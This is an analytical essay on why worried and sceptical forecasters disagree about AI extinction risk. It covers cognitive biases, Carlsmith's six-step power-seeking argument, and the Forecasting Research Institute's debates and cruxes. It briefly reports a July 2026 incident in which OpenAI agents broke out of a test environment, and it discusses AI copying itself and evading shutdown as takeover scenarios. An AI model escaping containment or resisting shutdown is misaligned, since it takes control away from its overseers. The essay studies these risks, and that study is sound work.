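Availability affects estimates because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. People asked about causes of death guessed that accidents kill as many people as disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many. Two psychologists then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the coverage.

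Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember an example of it. He compares them to people who live on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood in recent memory as the worst that could happen. Many of them refuse flood insurance even when the government sells it far below cost.

But availability could also push estimates of AI risk up, because films have often shown machines killing people. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar point from the sceptics' side, that AI companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Either effect could be larger. But few of the Britons in Elsey and Moss's survey thought of AI unprompted, so forty years of films about killer robots can't have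 made it come to mind very easily as a real danger.

The missing memory also complicates the argument from past false alarms. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as ways in which people expected industrial technology to destroy civilization, and points out that civilization is still here. Suppose that each of the four really had a 10% chance of destroying it by now. The chance of surviving all of them would be

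$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%,$$

so our survival is weak evidence against estimates of that size. It is strong evidence against anyone who gave 90% to each, because the chance of surviving would then be one in ten thousand. Defenders of the worried sometimes add that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. That is true, but it doesn't excuse predictions of mass famine or resource wars, which would have left plenty of witnesses. Palladium itself grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning.

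A third bias probably affects people who like AI. When psychologists told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, the people rated its risks as lower, although they had learnt nothing about the risks. They seemed to be consulting a general feeling that the technology was good or bad. Yudkowsky says he once made this mistake. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. Someone who detests AI companies could make the opposite mistake. But this bias can't easily explain why many effective altruists and rationalists expect AI to bring both enormous benefits and a serious chance of extinction.

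### Why a good story seems likely

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted for years that AI will destroy humanity. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the forecast's two endings, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

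Each of those details makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If an AI decided to kill everyone, there might be a 50% chance that it would use biological weapons, a 50% chance that it would then trigger them with a spray, and a 50% chance that it would then finish with drones. The full story would be an eighth as likely as the decision to kill. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, researchers asked professional analysts at a forecasting congress how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though their scenario also required an invasion.

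The fallacy can also affect what people are willing to pay. Researchers asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok what they would spend on insurance against terrorism. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, while another would pay $7.44 to cover the whole trip, including that flight.

Yudkowsky described these two experiments in his chapter, and warned futurists that every detail they add makes a forecast less likely to be right. So critics who say the worried have fallen for vivid stories are making an argument that the worried side's own best-known writer taught. He also used it against people who are less worried. A detailed reassurance, such as "we needn't fear this weapon, because a UN commission will control it until somebody invents a defence", depends on several things going right, and it can fail at any of them.

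His other point is that extinction could happen in many ways, and people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there are seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%.$$

The same research therefore implies that people will overestimate the probability of the ending of "AI 2027" and underestimate the probability of extinction from all causes combined. A high p(doom) looks more suspicious if it comes from one particular story than if it comes from considering many.

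### Numbers without data

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" that leading effective altruists give estimates of existential risk that are far too high. His first case study was Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change. Thorstad thinks the scientific evidence supports a lower figure. He concludes from cases like this that estimates of existential risk can be too high by orders of magnitude and sometimes rest on very slim evidence.

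Thorstad also objects to what he calls a regression to the inscrutable, in which concern shifts to the dangers that are hardest to check, as Garfinkel suspected too. Ord's estimates fit this pattern, since they are lowest for asteroids, which astronomers can count, higher for climate change, which scientists can model, and highest for AI, which nobody can study in its dangerous form. Thorstad takes this as a sign that the high estimates persist because nobody can refute them. But we would expect poor evidence about a new technology whether or not it was dangerous. People who know very little about a risk will often pick a number between 1% and 90% because those are the numbers people use, though one in a million may fit the evidence as well as 10% does.

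People are usually more confident than their knowledge justifies. Researchers asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what the odds were that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time, which justifies odds of about 9 to 1. This counts against anyone who is 99% sure that AI will kill us, and against a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million. It doesn't count much against estimates of 5% or 20%, because people who give them are already unsure.

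### Is intelligence the same as power?

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate because he was tired of hearing people like himself called paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that formal debates reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. He said he agreed with Alexander about almost everything, including rationality and effective altruism "in their original, lower-case versions", but still thought most of the doom scenarios were preposterous. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

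In his letter, Pinker first argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to machines and ends in omniscience. He says a real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replies that GPT-6, OpenAI's current language model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case needs nothing more philosophical than that. If GPT-9 is more intelligent still, he argues, a model will eventually be more intelligent than people. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper that purports to prove that no machine can be larger than a human being. "Larger" has no single meaning, since a snake is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still larger than a person. Alexander also cites evidence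 that the abilities of AI models rise together. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and one study found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepts that today's models are worse than people at some things, but expects further progress to close those gaps.

Alexander's strongest evidence against Pinker is Pinker's own record of predictions. By his account, Pinker began doubting in 2019 that language models would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after you put down two and added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would learn to do such things and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in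 the morning and evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that Pinker concedes in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

Alexander has the better argument here. A sceptic who was wrong three times about where progress would stop should be less confident about where it will stop next. But Pinker also said that intelligence has to work through observation and experiment, and the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 isn't evidence against that, because a model could be better than any person at every test and still have to wait for a culture to grow in a dish.

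Grace develops this objection further than Pinker does. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived. Most human power comes from knowledge that millions of people have accumulated and shared, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person probably wouldn't out-invent a society. Some tasks also leave little room to do better. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. However, Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and working together, in which case this objection might make little difference to the eventual outcome. It is a stronger objection to the idea that one machine could take over in a week than to the idea that millions could take over in twenty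 years.

Pinker's other main complaint is that the doom scenarios confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book in defence of progress, he argued that evolution gave humans both, but a machine that is good at finding ways to reach a goal needn't have the goal of ruling anybody. He makes the same point in the open letter, according to ITHome.

The communities usually answer with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. The OpenAI agents behind the break-in of July 2026 are a small example, since nobody had to give them an urge to conquer. But they weren't trying to take over anything beyond what the test seemed to require. The case shows how an AI can do harm without a lust for power, but it provides little evidence about whether one would try to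 disempower humanity.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their language suggests. ITHome reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, wants better safety research too, and an international agreement to slow AI down.

### How strong is the pressure?

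Grace thinks the usual argument for AI risk has a gap. People who make it identify some pressure towards disaster, then reason as if any such pressure, however weak, would be enough to cause it.

AI systems face real pressures to become goal-directed. Companies want systems that pursue goals without constant instruction, and a system with inconsistent goals has some reason to make them more consistent. But these pressures don't establish how goal-directed a system will be by a given date. Grace describes a long range of possible systems, from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. An AI might help to run Walmart very profitably without ever considering whether it could do better by manipulating everybody's brains. Customers would also push against extreme goal-directedness, since few people want to buy an assistant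 that would build a mining empire to control the temperature.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to instrumental convergence. The argument that AI threatens human extinction depends on the much stronger claim that AI systems would keep seeking power until humanity had permanently lost control, and he argues that none of the leading defences establishes this claim.

The two objections show that a list of pressures, however long, isn't an estimate of the risk, because an estimate has to say how likely each step is. They don't show that the pressures are weak. A worried person can accept both objections and reply that somebody should measure the pressures before companies build the systems.

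### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided what he considered the core argument into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and his 5% estimate comes from those probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
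| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

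Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt his own argument. The second claim might be false, because collections of specialised programs might do most jobs without any planning. The fourth might be false because smaller accidents could frighten people into acting first. He also didn't think a trillion dollars of damage would inevitably grow into a complete loss of control, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

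Small changes to these judgements change the total a lot. In the next table, each of the first five probabilities changes by the same amount and the last stays at 95%.

| Change to each of the first five | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| 5 points lower | 3.1% |
| None | 5.1% |
| 5 points higher | 8.0% |
| 10 points higher | 12% |

Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they are 40% or 45% confident in something, so a person with Carlsmith's views could as easily have said 3% or 8%. Carlsmith himself says that his best guess moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and recent thoughts. When he tried low and high values for every step, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising the probability of each step by ten percentage points would be enough to produce that increase,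 so he needn't have changed his mind dramatically about any of them.

Sceptics can use the calculation to show what happens when people forget to multiply. The six probabilities average 64%, and four of them are 65% or higher. Someone who hears the argument as a story and finds each step fairly believable may conclude that the whole story is fairly believable too. Multiplied together, Carlsmith's own numbers give it a one-in-twenty chance. He was also generally suspicious of the argument because it describes one very specific way things could go.

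Yudkowsky makes the opposite objection, that breaking an argument into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and lists three ways this could happen.

People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Even if disaster were certain, someone who never went above 90% for any of the six steps would estimate its probability at $0.9^6$, or 53%, at most. With twenty steps, the estimate would be at most 12%.

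They may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose that five steps all depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. We think the two cases are equally likely, so each step taken alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying gives

$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%.$$

But the right answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9^5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.3^5 \approx 30\%.$$

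The first method goes wrong because anyone who saw the first few steps come true would realise that AI was probably hard to control, and would raise her estimates for the remaining steps. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to include this adjustment, but it isn't easy to make. To estimate the probability of his fifth step correctly, he has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and judge what people who had let that happen would do next.

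Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This supports his estimate less than it seems to, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. A better test would be to give the three-step version to people who had never seen the six-step one. Superforecasters later worked through the six steps too, in one of several attempts to settle the dispute by argument.

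One can also write the steps the other way round. Suppose that humanity survives only if five things go right, such as companies testing honestly and governments reacting in time, and that each has an 80% chance given the ones before. Then

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%,$$

and p(doom) is 67%. The arithmetic is as good as Carlsmith's. The answer is so different because this version assumes that disaster happens unless people prevent it, whereas his assumes that things go well unless several things go wrong. Multiplying can't tell us which assumption is right, and that is probably where most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Carlsmith lies. For someone like Carlsmith, who did multiply, the danger of going too low seems greater than the danger of forgetting to. For someone who got her number from a story, it is the other way round.

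### Who took part in the experiments?

The people in the experiments on birds, causes of death, Poland and Bangkok were members of the public, students and professional analysts. They weren't chosen for being effective altruists, rationalists or sceptics about AI. Both sides have assumed that the findings apply to their opponents.

They may apply less, or more, to people who have spent years reading about biases. Political scientists gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and found that the students who knew most about politics were the most biased, because they had more material for attacking the arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky warned that knowing about biases could have the same effect on his readers, and that each new bias they learnt about would make them stupider if they looked for errors mainly in other people's arguments.

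Experiments by Schubert and his co-authors provide direct evidence about scope neglect among people close to the communities. People who work to reduce existential risk were far more likely than the public to regard extinction as uniquely bad, so they do seem to respond more to the size of what is at stake. But this is a difference in values, so it can't show that their probability estimates are any better.

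Field's small reading experiment comes closest to testing whether vivid writing makes people more worried, and it found no clear effect. Few of his respondents worked on AI safety, though, so we learn little about effective altruists and rationalists.

The remaining charges are about particular arguments or individuals. Anyone can check whether a published case for AI risk treats a weak pressure as an overwhelming one, and Grace and Thorstad have good examples, but the text doesn't show how much any effective altruist's or rationalist's p(doom) depends on that step. The evidence that Pinker underestimated language models and the evidence of Carlsmith's shifting moods are about those two people, not their sides as a whole. Carlsmith also worried that talking mostly to concerned friends had affected his judgement.

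Researchers could easily test members directly. They could recruit a few hundred members and a few hundred outsiders with similar knowledge of AI, and randomly assign each person to read Carlsmith's argument in six steps, in three steps, or as a detailed story. If members gave much higher probabilities after the story than after the six steps, and outsiders didn't, the sceptics' charge would have some support. If members' answers stayed the same while outsiders' answers moved, Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the essays on bias had helped somewhat.

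## What happened when the worried and the unworried argued it out?

The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and unworried people together in 2022 and again in 2023, and neither side moved much. If sceptics gave low estimates of AI risk because they had never heard good arguments for it, or effective altruists gave high ones because they mostly talk to one another, a few weeks of discussion should have brought their estimates closer together.

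Sharing information removes disagreement that came from missing information, but it doesn't necessarily remove disagreement that came from different starting probabilities. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people can't go on disagreeing if they reason perfectly, start from the same probabilities, and know each other's current estimates and each other's rationality. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%, and both accept that some new evidence is three times as likely if AI is going to be catastrophic than if it isn't. The sceptic should move to 0.3% and the worried person to 50%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points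 to about 50.

### Four months and few converts

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even among the most active, although the tournament paid for persuasive reasoning. The most and least worried participants gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about what it would lead to.

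Several participants blamed the format. One thought that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". He also suspected that experts overrated the risks and superforecasters underrated them. Another had often changed his mind in conversation, but wasn't sure he ever had in a comment thread. A third had a dozen team-mates, most of them anonymous. He spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

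Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months spent discussing AI alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Peter McCluskey, one of the worried participants, admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he wasn't prepared to argue with them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote both men in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and describe a second project that gave the arguments a better chance.

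### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Open Philanthropy funded the second project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruist community, and expected them to put the chance above 10%.

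These sceptics had already heard months of argument and stayed below 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. The institute also didn't seek out people in the middle, who might have been more open to persuasion.

The sceptics got most of the preparation. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Sceptics and concerned participants also met in pairs by video every two weeks. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

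Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Permanent loss of control with a large surviving population didn't count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the focus on extinction and collapse confusing, because he broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

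| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Expressed as odds, though, the concerned group's median fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the two sides moved by similar proportions.

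Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were responding to AI risk better than they had expected, which was news from outside the project, as GPT-4 had just come out. A fourth had learnt more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth now thought that an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

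The two groups mostly understood each other. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants could explain that extinction would require many unprecedented failures and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics could explain that controlling AI is a difficult technical problem and that competition gives companies reasons to hurry. The sceptics also expected their opponents to argue for caution about a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, but their opponents rarely made that argument. The participants may not have felt the force of the arguments they summarised, but they had not misunderstood them in the most basic way.

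Academics who try this sort of exercise report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those pairs had run new studies together, which nobody can do for human extinction. When the team published on the AI-risk project again, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the subtitle mentioned only the "limits" of such collaborations, instead of their "potential and pitfalls" as before.

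### What would change their minds by 2030?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

There is a limit to how much anyone can expect to move. If a sceptic now says 0.1%, and there is a chance $x$ that she will later say at least 1%, then consistency requires

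$$x \times 1\% \le 0.1\%, \quad\text{so}\quad x \le 10\%.$$

If she thought a tenfold rise was more likely than that, her estimate should already be higher. So a typical sceptic was unlikely to name a crux that she expected to bring her close to 25%.

The table lists some of the strongest cruxes. The last column gives the share of the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant that the answer would remove on average. Each figure is the median across all 121 possible pairs. A negative number means that the pair would expect to end up further apart.

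| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% | 5.4% |
| Two great powers at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% | 2.1% |
| AI needs 100 times less computing power for the same top performance, within one month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 32% | 1.4% |
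| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% | 0.6% |
| AI kills large numbers of people twice, with more deaths the second time | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% | −0.9% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | −2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% | −10.3% |

The best crux was whether the testing group METR or a similar organisation would find the three abilities in the first row. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. The two began 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would push them to about 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would bring them to 19.2. Blake thought a yes 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about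 22%, so on average their gap would be

$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

points. That is about one point less than before, or roughly 5% of the gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the percentages in the table on a logarithmic scale, so they differ slightly from this one.)

The best crux narrows the gap mainly if several more years pass without these abilities appearing and the concerned participants become a little less worried. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if the abilities did appear, but they gave that only a 1% chance. Some of the concerned participants thought that finding them would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught them in time.

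The five researchers in the last row include Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. If they and a colleague halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably expected that whatever convinced someone whose reasoning they trusted would convince them too, rather than planning to copy their friends, but they didn't extend that trust to the other side.

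Some popular topics made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies released a model. Participants also discussed whether the world economy would grow by 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance, the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would have no effect.

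These conditional forecasts are unstable. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if two deadly AI events happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. Most of them also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three then lowered theirs because of the political response to GPT-4, so people seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds.

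### Have any of the cruxes resolved?

Nearly all the cruxes have a deadline around 2030, so it is too early for any to have resolved as a no, though an event could settle one early as a yes. The break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, is close to the real-world demonstration that many sceptics had asked for. It doesn't by itself settle the METR question, which resolves as a yes only if evaluators conclude that models can do three things, including evading deactivation "in the wild".

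It may be hard to say when that has happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked whether a system would count if it started a new copy whenever someone switched one off, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters. He thought breaking in was much harder than meeting the question's other criteria, and that people would need a team of engineers to do it. One sceptic had also warned that a yes might mean the criteria were met "only barely". The institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates now rather than wait until 2030, and see whether the sceptics have changed theirs as they said they would.

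### Where the burden of proof lies

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within a few decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will remain safe alongside something much more intelligent than themselves, since many large mammals disappeared after humans reached their continents.

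One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Sceptics list what has to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while worried people list what has to go right for it to survive. As we saw with Carlsmith's steps, either method can give a plausible-looking answer.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, because the world is complicated and theories about it usually fail somewhere. The concerned replied that past cases are a poor guide to a technology that would change almost everything. The two sides also disagreed about whether an AI would have any reason to kill people. Blake pointed out that nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach. His opponents answered that an AI pursuing almost any large goal would want the land, energy and materials that people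 use, and might also regard people as a threat.

The two groups disagreed less about AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and expected robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build AI this capable and then not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

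This difference in pace helps explain why the two sides look closer over a longer period. Participants considered a wider set of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these disasters | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
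| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly. The concerned group's estimate for the period before 2100 is less than five times the sceptics', compared with 250 times on the original question. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the thousand-year result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Several of the sceptics disliked the label for that reason, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

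The two groups still disagreed when the question didn't depend on whether a few people would survive. The worried group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' higher long-run figures also depend on events hundreds of years away, which nobody has shown any skill at forecasting.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises of such arguments into definitions, facts, causes and moral views. Participants in the 2023 project shared a definition of catastrophe and didn't have to agree on how bad it would be. Their largest remaining disagreements were about causes, such as whether very capable AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people would react in time.

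### Superforecasters read Carlsmith

Asking sceptics which step of an argument they reject is another way to find the source of a disagreement. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked some of them to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Carlsmith describes the exercise in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters also answered three questions about when AGI would arrive and one about the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

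This is more informative than a single p(doom), because two people could give the same final number while disagreeing with Carlsmith about different things. Someone who accepts that companies will build power-seeking systems, but expects people to stop them after the first accidents, disagrees with him more about how governments and companies will act than about the technology. A superforecaster who doubts that such systems are possible by 2070 disagrees with him about the technology.

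But Carlsmith's choice of steps may influence the answers. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the report for laying out how humanity might fall into catastrophe rather than how it would reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. The reviewer thinks this could push Carlsmith and his readers towards estimates of the risk that are too low. If so, superforecasters who followed Carlsmith's steps might reject his conclusion partly because of how he laid out the argument. Giving half of them a list of what must go right instead would show how much the layout matters.

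### What the stalemate shows

The 2023 project is good evidence against the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew the arguments. These sceptics read the case for AI risk, questioned people who believe it, and could repeat it accurately, but their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Open Philanthropy's staff had helped to choose both the reading and the opponents, so the sceptics can't have missed the case that worried people consider strong. The project is almost as good evidence against the idea that effective altruists would worry less if they met clever people who disagreed. The concerned group did so for eight weeks, and half of those who became less worried gave the news as their reason. However, they put in fewer hours than the sceptics, so the test of their openness was weaker.

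The project included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the results don't show how an undecided machine-learning researcher or a newcomer to effective altruism, who may have no settled view to defend, would respond.

It also doesn't show who is biased. A forecaster with a reputation for caution may be reluctant to say that the world has a one-in-five chance of ending, and a safety researcher may be reluctant to conclude that her career rests on a mistake. Either could spend 80 hours on the arguments without changing their mind. But so could two unbiased people, if one starts from how rarely species like ours go extinct within a century and the other from the extinction of the mammoths.

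Averaging the two groups' estimates doesn't free an outsider from choosing a starting point either, because the result depends on the type of average. The final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. The first is close to the worried group's view, and the second is closer to the sceptics', at least in percentage points.

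## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

Nobody has died out since the 2022 tournament, but this tells us almost nothing about who was right. Suppose that one person gives a 25% chance of catastrophe over 75 years and another gives 0.4%, and that both think the danger is the same every year. Their chances of seeing four years without a catastrophe are

$$0.75^{4/75} \approx 98.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.996^{4/75} \approx 99.98\%.$$

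Both forecasters expected what happened. If we initially thought each was equally likely to be right, we should now favour the calmer one by about 50.4 to 49.6. Even after 75 years without a catastrophe, we should favour her by only about 4 to 3.

Most worried people also expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so in their view the early years would be the safest. Even the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.02%. The lack of a catastrophe so far would count heavily against someone who had given a 90% chance of one by now, but very few people in either community gave such a forecast.

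So we have to look at the record of forecasts about nearer and smaller events, and ask how much we can learn from it about the large one.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

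Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
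| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were surprised too, but less so. The four misses aren't independent, because one mistake about language models would produce them all. If we treat them as a single event, the results favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give about 65 to 1.

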